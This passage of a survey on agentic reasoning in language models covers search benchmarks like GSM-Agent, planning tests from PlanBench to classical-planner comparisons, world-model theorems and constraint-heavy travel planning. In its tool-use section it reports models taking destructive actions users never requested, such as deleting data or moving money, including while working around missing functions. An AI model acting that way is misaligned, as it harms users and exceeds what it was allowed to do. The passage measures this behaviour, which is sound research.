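| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.4% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 1.9 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.0% | 2.1 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 0.9 | 8% |
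| Qwen3-235B | 19.3% | 1.1 | 19% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% | 2.1 | 9% |

These problems are easy when the documents are in the prompt. Moving the documents into the database lowered GPT-5's score by about 33 points and DeepSeek-V3's by up to 80. On a sample of 100 problems, o3's small lead over GPT-5 is not meaningful, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't show what current models can do. The comparison between the two settings is still useful because the arithmetic is the same in both.

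Some of the difficulty comes from the size of the database. When Zhu and colleagues cut it to a quarter, o3's accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. In the full version, 12% of the problems were not solved by any model, and some of those may be faulty, since a language model wrote and checked the documents.

GPT-5 answered 67% of the problems correctly but found every document for only 52%. It must have solved at least 15% without finding every document, and more if it ever found them all and still answered wrongly. The most likely explanation is that some documents were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues had a model split up the problems and told it to turn implicit knowledge into explicit premises. If a problem depends on a week having seven days, for example, that fact may have become a separate document that GPT-5 didn't need.

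A model may also guess a missing number from the rest of the story, or have memorized the original problem, since GSM8K is public and the conversion kept its numbers. One of these shortcuts must be fairly common, because DeepSeek-V3 found every document for only 8% of the problems but answered 19% correctly, with fewer than one tool call per problem on average.

A model can also find every document and still answer incorrectly. In the smallest version of the database, one-sixteenth the full size, GPT-4o found every document for 47% of the problems but answered only 35% correctly. The search-complete rate is best read as a measure of how thoroughly a model searched, not as a ceiling on its accuracy.

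### More searches or better ones

In the table, the models that searched more were usually more accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested whether searching more would help the weaker ones by telling three open models to continue whenever they tried to stop. Kimi K2 went from 5 tool calls per problem to 25. It found every document for 44% of problems, up from 24%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick made three times as many calls, and its accuracy fell from 20% to 13%.

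Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra rounds bring only marginal gains. That is a little too strong, since Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy from 12.5% to 25.5%, though with ten times as many calls. Kimi had the missing facts in its context far more often than before but got hardly any more answers right, so the problem must have been in the steps after the search.

To see where the models searched, the researchers then grouped the documents into 250 clusters by meaning, such as grocery receipts or youth sports statistics, and assigned each search to the cluster nearest to its wording. A search counts as exploration if it falls in a new cluster, exploitation if it stays in the same cluster as the previous search, and a revisit if it returns to a cluster the agent had left. Turning the page also counts as exploitation.

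One of o3's runs shows why a revisit can help. The question asked how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, and answering it required information from six documents. An early search for a "pay ledger" reached the right cluster of financial records but missed the document o3 needed. After looking elsewhere, o3 searched that cluster again with simpler wording and found Becky's discount record. Much later, it learned from another document that the purchase was apples from a particular grocery, and it used those details to find both price labels on its 34th call.

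Across models, accuracy rose strongly with the share of calls that were revisits, rose weakly with the share that were exploration, and fell with the share that were exploitation. Revisits made up 24.6% of o3's calls and 16.8% of GPT-5's, compared with 0.6% of GPT-4o's. This is a correlation, and part of it follows from the definitions, because a model has to search at least three times before it can leave a cluster and come back. A model that stops after one search therefore can't have any revisits. The pattern still holds after a partial correction. In runs that reached three or more clusters, revisits made up 30% of o3's calls, 26% of GPT-5's and 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

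Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by giving models an extra tool called Revisit, which works exactly like Search but comes with an instruction to use it for returning to earlier queries. For comparison, they tried a prompt that only told the model to think more.

| Model | Accuracy without help | With the Revisit tool | With a prompt to think more | Share of revisits, before and after adding the tool |
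|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3% | 45.7% | 31.0% | 0.4% → 10.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.4% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 11.6% → 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 28.1% | not listed | 0% → 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% | 15.7% | 18.3% | 4.3% → 4.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.0% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 2.6% → 0% |

Only Qwen3-235B clearly fits the hypothesis. Kimi K2 gained just as much from being told to think. Maverick got worse, partly because it followed the required answer format in only 25% of runs, down from 97% before the change. DeepSeek-V3 gained most from adding the Revisit tool together with a similar Explore tool. Its accuracy rose to 41.7%, but its share of revisits was still zero.

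The forced searches are also evidence against the idea that revisiting by itself improves accuracy. They raised Kimi's share of revisits to 31.6%, higher than o3's, but its accuracy stayed near 40%. Good searchers may well revisit when they notice a gap, and forcing a model to revisit doesn't enable it to notice gaps.

### When another search is worth its cost

A search costs time and money, so an agent should search again only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, turned this into something measurable. They saved an agent's history at a given moment, called x, and ran the agent several times from that point in each of two ways. In one, it had to answer with what it had. In the other, it could make up to three more searches first. The value of searching is the difference in the probability of a correct answer:

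Δ(x) = p(correct | may search, x) − p(correct | must answer now, x)

When asked where the poet Leonard Nathan was born, the agent answered correctly in one of four runs without search and in all four runs with search. The estimated gain from searching is 75 percentage points for that question, but this is rough because there were only four runs in each condition.

Searching is worthwhile when Δ(x) is greater than λ × (extra tokens ÷ 1000), where λ is the price of a thousand tokens as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. Ning and colleagues mostly use λ = 0.005, which fits a price of $1 per million tokens and a value of 20 cents for each additional correct answer.

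On 400 questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia, allowing the model to search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. The 4.2-point gain exceeds the 2.9-point penalty assigned to the extra 5,760 tokens, so always searching is slightly better than never searching, but it would be worse if the penalty per token were doubled.

These averages hide large differences between questions. In a larger set of 1,632 questions, the average gain was 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21.4. Searching has no effect on many questions, but for some it determines whether the answer is correct. An agent that could tell which questions need a search would save a lot of tokens without losing accuracy.

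Ning and colleagues found that it is hard to predict how much searching will help an agent on a given question. They trained simple statistical models on past runs to predict outcomes. The models learned which questions the agent would probably get right, but they explained less than 2% of the variation in how much searching helped. Increasing the training data to 1,100 questions made almost no difference. An agent may be likely to fail because it lacks a fact that a search would supply, or because it will fail whether or not it searches, and the probability of success doesn't distinguish the two. The predictors were fairly basic, however, so a richer model might do better.

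An agent could also test itself before deciding whether to search. Ning and colleagues had it answer twice without searching and search only if the two answers differed. The answers agreed 65% of the time, which saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching. But the two trial answers used 2,210 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points because the agent sometimes gave the same wrong answer twice. Overall, the method was worse than always searching. A selector that saw two trial runs of each option did 2.5 points better than the best fixed rule when the tokens for those runs weren't counted. The trial runs therefore provide useful information, but getting it this way uses too many tokens.

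How much a search helps depends heavily on what the model can already answer from memory. The agent in *SearchHorizonBench* could answer over two thirds of the 400 questions that way. In GSM-Agent, the facts are in documents about invented purchases, so the first few searches help far more, and DeepSeek-V3's tendency to stop after about one is a serious mistake.

Some other agents also stop too early. *HALT* (2026) used a separate model to judge when a search agent had gathered enough evidence. A 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before that point on 51% of questions from HotpotQA and 79% from MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions need more facts. These figures are estimates because the judging model can be wrong, but they are consistent with the low search counts in GSM-Agent.

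### If every action is a tool call

One could argue that agentic reasoning is just skilled tool use, because a search is a tool call, a revisit is another, and even a final answer could be a call to a tool named "answer".

Every action an agent takes can be described as a tool call, but that description doesn't explain how the agent chooses between actions. In the formal model, the tools fix the set of actions that the agent can take and influence what it observes afterwards. The policy gives the probability of each action in that set. If the choice matters, two agents with identical tools should be able to behave very differently.

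In GSM-Agent, every model had the same two tools, but accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 68.5%. Failures in the mechanics of tool use don't explain the general pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its answers in the required format 99% of the time but got only 25% of them right, after fewer than two searches per problem. One exception was DeepSeek-R1, which Zhu and colleagues excluded because it made practically no calls, as its call format was different.

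Accuracy also depends on the tools. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the component that matches searches to documents with a weaker one, o3's accuracy fell from 68% to 56%. This drop is substantial but much smaller than the range between models.

In Kovalenko and Redchych's results, Llama-xLAM-2-8B passed 77.0% of the 200 Berkeley conversations with nothing missing, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 71.5%. Claude made 459 more lookups than the reference solutions, while the smaller model made only 67 more. But the smaller model took 48 destructive actions that the user hadn't requested, such as deleting data or moving money, compared with Claude's 17. When Kovalenko and Redchych counted such actions and duplicated changes as failures, Claude came out ahead, passing 69.0% to the smaller model's 62.5%.

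The researchers also tried improving the tool descriptions, which originally gave the arguments and outputs but didn't mention that a call deletes, sends or pays. They added labels stating whether each tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether it is safe to repeat. None of the eight models they tested changed measurably. Unrequested destructive actions fell slightly for three and rose for five. This shows that a model can have better information about its tools and still choose in the same way. It doesn't show that the models couldn't use the labels, because they weren't told to.

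In one Berkeley category, the function that a request needs is missing. If the missing function moves files, a model can instead copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed attempts to work around missing functions, and 14% to 24% of each model's attempts reached the state that the reference solution would have produced. Other attempts did damage with the remaining tools. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls in this category.

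It is clearer to keep the narrow meaning of "tool use" and say, as Zhu and Cai do, that tool use is necessary but not sufficient. A broader definition that included every decision around the call would cover most of what they list as the model's job: choosing the right subgoal, filling in the arguments, recognising when an observation is incomplete or misleading, keeping track of what matters, and stopping for the right reason. But a score of 95% on simple function calls would no longer be evidence of tool use in that sense, because it measures only a small part of it.

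Agentic reasoning doesn't always need tools. An agent in GSM-Agent can't look up a receipt without its search tool, but the text adventures described earlier require no tools. Models can also fail at planning in puzzles that involve no tools. An agent that makes every tool call correctly can still plan a trip that exceeds the budget, or follow a habit from training after the rules of its tools have changed.

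## Planning over many steps

Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. It matters whenever the right action now depends on what has to happen later. An agent can choose the right actions and still fail by taking them in the wrong order.

The simplest alternative to planning is to take whichever action seems to bring the goal closest. Suppose there are three blocks on a table, with C on top of A and B standing alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C achieves half of the goal in one move, but A is now under two blocks, and the agent has to take the tower apart to free it. Moving C to the table first achieves neither half of the goal but allows a solution in three moves, while starting by putting B on C takes at least five.

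The move that looks best may be impossible because of an unmet precondition, a fact that has to be true before an action can be taken. In a block-stacking task, for example, the agent can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Other actions become useful only much later. An agent that has to tighten nuts at a gate needs a spanner, but picking one up on the way brings no visible progress. Some mistakes are also permanent. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes around a grid but can't pull them, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. An agent that judged moves by distance would still choose that push if it brought the box closer to its target.

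### What a planning task consists of

In the standard definition, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, also use, a planning task has an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts that it makes true, add(a), and facts that it makes false, del(a). The agent can take the action in state s only if s contains all of pre(a), and the next state is

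s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck delivering a package from Paris to London. One way to write its "drive" action is:

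```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for particular trucks and cities. If the truck and the package both start in Paris, this plan is valid:

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
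| Load the package | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Package in Paris | Package in truck |
| Drive to London | Truck in Paris, Paris connected to London | Truck in Paris | Truck in London |
| Unload the package | Truck in London, package in truck | Package in truck | Package in London |

Facts that aren't in an action's description stay the same, so the package is still in the truck after the drive. If the truck leaves Paris first, the package can't be loaded because it is still there.

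Planning gets harder as the number of steps grows. With ten possible actions at each step, a twenty-step plan has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Classical planners, programs that take PDDL files and search for a plan, avoid trying most of them by estimating how far each state is from the goal.

### Any plan or the shortest plan

Finding a valid plan is a different problem from finding the shortest or most efficient one. In an example from PlanBench, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, then red to the table, then orange onto red. This plan is valid but takes six actions, two per move. Four are enough, because red could have stayed on blue.

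Classical planners can prove that a plan is the shortest possible, which language models cannot guarantee, but the search often runs out of memory on large tasks. Corrêa and colleagues consider finding the shortest plan fundamentally harder than finding any valid plan, and think classical planners keep a decisive advantage there. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), however, reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept producing near-optimal plans for block stacking and related graph puzzles at sizes where classical search failed. This was true both of search that guarantees the shortest plan and of faster search that doesn't. The two views are compatible because a model can find a plan close to the shortest without proving that it is.

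### When language models could not plan

For several years the best-known evidence on this subject came from PlanBench. Its main test has 600 problems from Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. InstructGPT-3 found a valid plan for 6.8% of them and GPT-4 for 34.3%. GPT-4 scored only 31.8% on the seemingly easier task of predicting the state after a given sequence of actions. This weakness matters for planning because a model has little basis for choosing actions if it can't work out their effects.

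Valmeekam and colleagues also scrambled the problems by replacing the names of objects, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings. Language models did much worse on these versions, although the change makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the formal structure. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but that no model of its kind reached 5% on a scrambled version. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the scrambled names back. The researchers argued that such models were retrieving something similar to plans in their training data.

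The same paper tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in the week after its release. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. Of the problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27% as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54%. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

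*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with the classical planner Fast Downward on 93 problems from five domains. The best two models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4% of the problems. They did well at stacking blocks and running elevators, but badly with a robot bartender that can hold only one object at a time. Of the steps o1 planned, 73.4% could be carried out.

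### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues published their results in November 2025 and revised them in 2026 to include newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. Some have as many as 477 blocks, and some require plans of more than 1,000 steps.

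Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program or call a planner. The validation program VAL then checked every plan step by step. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The strongest of the three, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 competition. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain the main systems solved.

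| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: stack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
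| Sokoban: push boxes | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so the claim that language models can't plan no longer holds. The evidence that they have overtaken classical planners is weaker. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it was 36 ahead. It was 25 behind across the other six domains, so the winner depends on the choice of domains. The three classical planners also have different strengths, and running all of them on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks.

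Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. An elevator can serve hundreds of passengers by going to each one's floor and then to their destination, and GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and built the towers from scratch, which works but may move blocks that were already in the right place. A very long valid plan can therefore come from accurately repeating a short procedure. The models were weakest in Sokoban and Rovers. This may be because Sokoban offers fewer such procedures, since one push can block another and some pushes are irreversible, and Rovers requires several vehicles to divide up the work.

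When every name was replaced by a random string, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 instead of 157. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain anyway, for example by inferring Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It did this for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport but never for Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It lost seven tasks in each group of four, which suggests that recognising the domain was not the reason for its success.

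Each model had a single attempt, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with real ones, although scrambling isn't expected to help. Scrambling generally made the tasks harder, and it also lengthened the models' reasoning, which sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of text). Classical planners typically solve their tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

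Later results on PlanBench are mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., 2025) mainly studies models that pass the problem to an external planner, but it also tests the models alone. On their own, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of a scrambled Blocksworld set and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. Across the four PlanBench sets, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged about 77%. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it ran with little or no reasoning. Another language model graded the answers, which is less reliable than using a validator, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

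### What these tests leave out

A PDDL task gives the language model much of what an agent normally has to find out. The prompt contains the complete rules and the full initial state, and every action does exactly what the rules specify. In the formal model from the first section, each observation would equal the state, and each action would lead to one known next state. The language model can therefore work out the entire plan without acting, which makes these tests a form of static reasoning.

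The search for Alice's purchases is different because the agent doesn't know what the documents contain until it reads them, so it can't write out all its searches at the start. It could prepare for every possible observation with a branching plan, but if each of ten searches can return any of five kinds of result, the plan needs almost ten million branches. A more practical method is to plan for the likely case and replan when something else happens. PlanBench includes a simple test of replanning. Partway through a plan, a block unexpectedly ends up on another block, and the model has to continue from there. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.1% of cases, more than when it planned from the beginning. However, the prompt included the change, while a real agent has to notice it.

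### Planning in advance or step by step

An agent that can observe its environment has to decide how many actions to commit to at once. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani et al., 2026) compares two approaches. In the first, the agent writes a complete list of tool calls and the harness runs them in order. If a call fails, the agent sees the results so far and replans the rest. In the second, the agent writes one call, sees its result and then chooses the next, as in ReAct.

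Suppose an agent is asked whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A full plan has four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two companies. The agent can write the last call before it knows who the parent company is, because a call can refer to the output of an earlier one.

The study used 2,044 questions about structured databases and 1,000 Wikipedia questions built from HotpotQA. Four models answered each question three times under each method, with nearly identical prompts, up to 30 tool calls and up to eight retries after failures. Each cell below lists accuracy in percent, first for planning in advance and then for going step by step.

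| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database) | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA (database) | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP (database) | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
| GraphQ (database) | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
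| HotpotQA (text search) | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

Planning in advance and going step by step scored within four points of each other in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Going step by step used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens, because the model has to reread the tool descriptions and the history before every call. The difference was largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools to describe. GPT-5-mini also wrote less text when it planned in advance, but the other three models wrote more.

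Otani and colleagues conclude that for well-defined data tasks, a full plan with replanning after failures is a sensible default. The database results support this, but the case is weaker for text search. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 scored 9.8 points higher working step by step than with a full plan, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.2 points higher. Both differences are statistically significant. The HotpotQA questions are also the closest in the study to the open-ended searches in GSM-Agent.

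Questions with longer chains of dependent calls, or with more parallel branches, were harder under both methods, and neither method handled them consistently better. The researchers also made the tools less forgiving, for example by returning only the top search result. In most cases the two methods lost similar amounts, even though the step-by-step agent checks every result. Gemini 3 Flash, however, lost 19.0 points on HotpotQA when it worked step by step, compared with 6.5 when it planned in advance.

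The main reason seems to be that Gemini got stuck. With the less forgiving search tool, it repeated the same call on 66.9% of HotpotQA questions when it went step by step and on 13.9% when it planned in advance. One question asked whether John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert was also a writer and producer. Going step by step, Gemini kept searching for Schlesinger's occupations and eventually sent the same query twice. When it had to write a whole new plan after each failure, it reworded the queries and moved on to Albert. Otani and colleagues suggest that planning all the way to the goal encourages the model to change strategy.

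There may be another cause. In the formal description, the step-by-step agent's history contains its earlier actions and observations but not its earlier thoughts. If the experiment worked the same way, that agent was at a disadvantage, because some models do much worse when the harness drops their past reasoning.

Replanning also depends on noticing that something has gone wrong. In this study, the agent made a new plan only when a call returned no valid result. A search that returned a receipt for the wrong Alice would count as valid, so the remaining calls would use the wrong price. An agent that reads each result might notice the mistake. Planning in advance therefore suits tasks where failures produce errors and a wrong step does no lasting harm.

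### Does a capable agent need a model of its environment?

To look ahead, an agent needs a way to predict what its actions will do. A PDDL file provides one, but websites and code repositories don't come with such a file. Researchers call a source of these predictions a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term is ambiguous and also covers video generators and learned simulators.

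*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model narrowly, as an approximation of the environment's transition function with a limit on its error. It proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain such a model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem also assumes that the agent always responds to the same history and goal with the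 same action, and that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. An agent with δ = 0 is therefore optimal for these goals.

If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. An agent that is competent at longer goals therefore needs a more accurate model.

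The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a truck's attempt to drive from Paris to London succeeds with an unknown probability p. The agent's goal is to make ten attempts, returning to Paris each time, and to bet correctly on whether more than r of them succeed. It must place the bet with its first action, say by flashing its lights for at most r successes or sounding its horn for more than r. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its best strategy is to pick the more likely outcome.

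If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore sounds its horn for every r up to 6, because more than r successes is the more likely outcome, and flashes its lights from 7 onwards, when at most r becomes more likely. Someone who sees these first actions can infer that p is about 0.7 without watching any drives or looking inside the agent. More attempts give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, but not when one is much more likely, so its choices still narrow p to a range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

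This argument does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next state. To choose between two roads that might take it to London in one step, the agent only needs to know which is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 3% and 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive a useful bound on any transition probability from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. When an agent has to reach a sequence of sub-goals, the size of the probabilities matters because they multiply. A route with two steps that each work 70% of the time succeeds 49% of the time, which is worse than a single step that works 60% of the time.

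The theorem concerns how far away an agent's goals are, not how many calls it writes before acting, which is what Otani and colleagues varied. A ReAct agent chooses one action at a time but isn't necessarily short-sighted in this sense. If it pursues distant goals well enough, the theorem applies to it.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

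The result shows that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The assumptions also exclude typical language model agents, which choose actions partly at random and see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided that δ is below one half.

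The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the environment behind the observations. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so acting at random after the first action is optimal in his proof. He expects that a time penalty might make the result false.

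Nobody has shown that a language model meets the competence condition in a realistic environment. A high success rate on shopping tasks is weak evidence of whether a model would bet correctly on how often a search will fail. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover environments with irreversible actions, such as a store where the agent can't undo a purchase or a Sokoban puzzle where a box can get stuck in a corner. An agent most needs to predict the result of an action before taking it in these cases.

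## Reasoning over constraints

A constraint is a requirement that a plan must meet, such as a deadline, a spending limit or a rule about what the agent may do. In the formal tasks of the previous section, the prompt listed every constraint as a precondition or a goal. An agent that books a trip has to gather its constraints from the user's request, timetables and booking pages. Many of these constraints apply to several choices at once.

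### Kinds of constraint

Suppose a traveller has to reach a meeting at 14:00 and can spend at most €300 on a train and one night in a hotel. The early train costs €140 and arrives at 13:00. The late one costs €60 and arrives at 15:30. The central hotel costs €170. The outer hotel costs €110 but requires two taxi rides at €20 each.

| Train | Hotel | Total cost | Arrival | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
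| Early | Central | €310 | 13:00 | No, €10 over the limit |
| Early | Outer | €290 | 13:00 | Yes |
| Late | Central | €230 | 15:30 | No, misses the meeting |
| Late | Outer | €210 | 15:30 | No, misses the meeting |

The deadline is a local constraint because the agent can reject the late train without knowing anything about hotels. The spending limit is a global constraint because it applies to the total price. A plan consisting of the choices x₁, …, xₙ is valid only if it satisfies every constraint, where a local constraint is a condition on one xᵢ and a global constraint is a condition on several of them together.

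Constraints also differ in how the agent learns of them. The deadline and the limit are explicit because the traveller stated both. The taxi fares are hidden until the agent looks up how to get from the outer hotel to the meeting. If each ride cost €26, the only valid plan would cost €302, but an agent that never checked the fares would still report €250.

Violating a hard constraint rules a plan out, while violating a soft one only makes the plan less desirable. For example, a traveller's wish to stay near the centre is soft if they would accept a hotel farther out rather than cancel the trip.

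The order of the bookings matters too. Suppose the agent first makes a non-refundable booking at the central hotel. The room costs less than €300 and doesn't affect when the train arrives, so the booking breaks no rule by itself. But it leaves €130, which is €10 too little for the early train, and the late train arrives too late for the meeting, so no valid plan remains. To avoid this, the agent has to check before each booking that there will still be at least one valid way to finish the plan. That is easy with four combinations, but ten choices with ten options each give ten billion combinations.

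### Plans that are almost right

TravelPlanner, an early benchmark for planning under constraints, contains 1,225 requests for trips of several days. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan for 0.6% of the requests, although it met individual constraints far more often. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, reasoning models later raised this rate to about 10%, and combining them with external programs that check the plans raised it to about 65%.

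*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) introduced a harder test with 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent has nine tools for searching a database of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, with about 7,700 records per task. It has to return a schedule accurate to the minute and an itemised budget. A sample plan for two days in Nanjing has 28 timed entries, including a five-minute walk from a museum to lunch. Its budget has to reflect that the party of three needs two hotel rooms but only one taxi.

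The researchers built each task backwards from a solution. They began with a route and a date, added personal requirements such as a flight after 7:00, and then added constraints that the agent can discover only through its tools. For example, an attraction may be closed on the planned day, or a flight may have only two seats left for a party of four. In the shopping tasks, coupon rules can make a cart with more expensive items the cheapest overall. Finally, the researchers adjusted the database so that exactly one best solution remained.

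A language model converts each travel plan into a fixed format, and ordinary code then scores it in three ways. The commonsense score covers eight areas, such as opening hours, travel times and correct cost totals. A plan earns one eighth of this score for each area in which it passes every check. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's stated requirements and 0 otherwise. Under the third measure, a plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect.

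GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, scored 88.5 on the commonsense measure and 83.3 on the personalised one, but only 35.0% of its travel plans were fully correct. The gap looks strange until one considers what the averages hide. A plan with seven of the eight areas right scores 87.5 on the first measure and fails the strict one. If GPT-5.2 got each area right 88.5% of the time, and its errors were independent of one another, the expected share of fully correct plans would be

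0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31

The actual share is slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that agents struggle to combine individually correct actions into a coherent whole. They may be right, but the gap alone doesn't show it, because occasional unrelated errors would produce a gap of about the same size.

Partial scores are a poor guide to how many plans are fully correct. On the latest leaderboard of Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's two partial scores, 86.1 and 80.3, are lower than GPT-5.2's, but more of its travel plans are fully correct (61.5%), so its errors must be concentrated in fewer plans. The published averages imply that Claude's incorrect plans failed 2.9 of the eight areas on average, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.2. Many of GPT-5.2's plans are therefore one or two corrections away from being valid.

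The ranking is different in shopping. Gemini 3 Flash, which gets only 5.9% of travel plans fully correct, leads with 61.6% of carts exactly right, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 61.4%. The March version also corrected wrong answers in some shopping tasks, so some of the failures in the original results were due to errors in the benchmark.

### Three types of error

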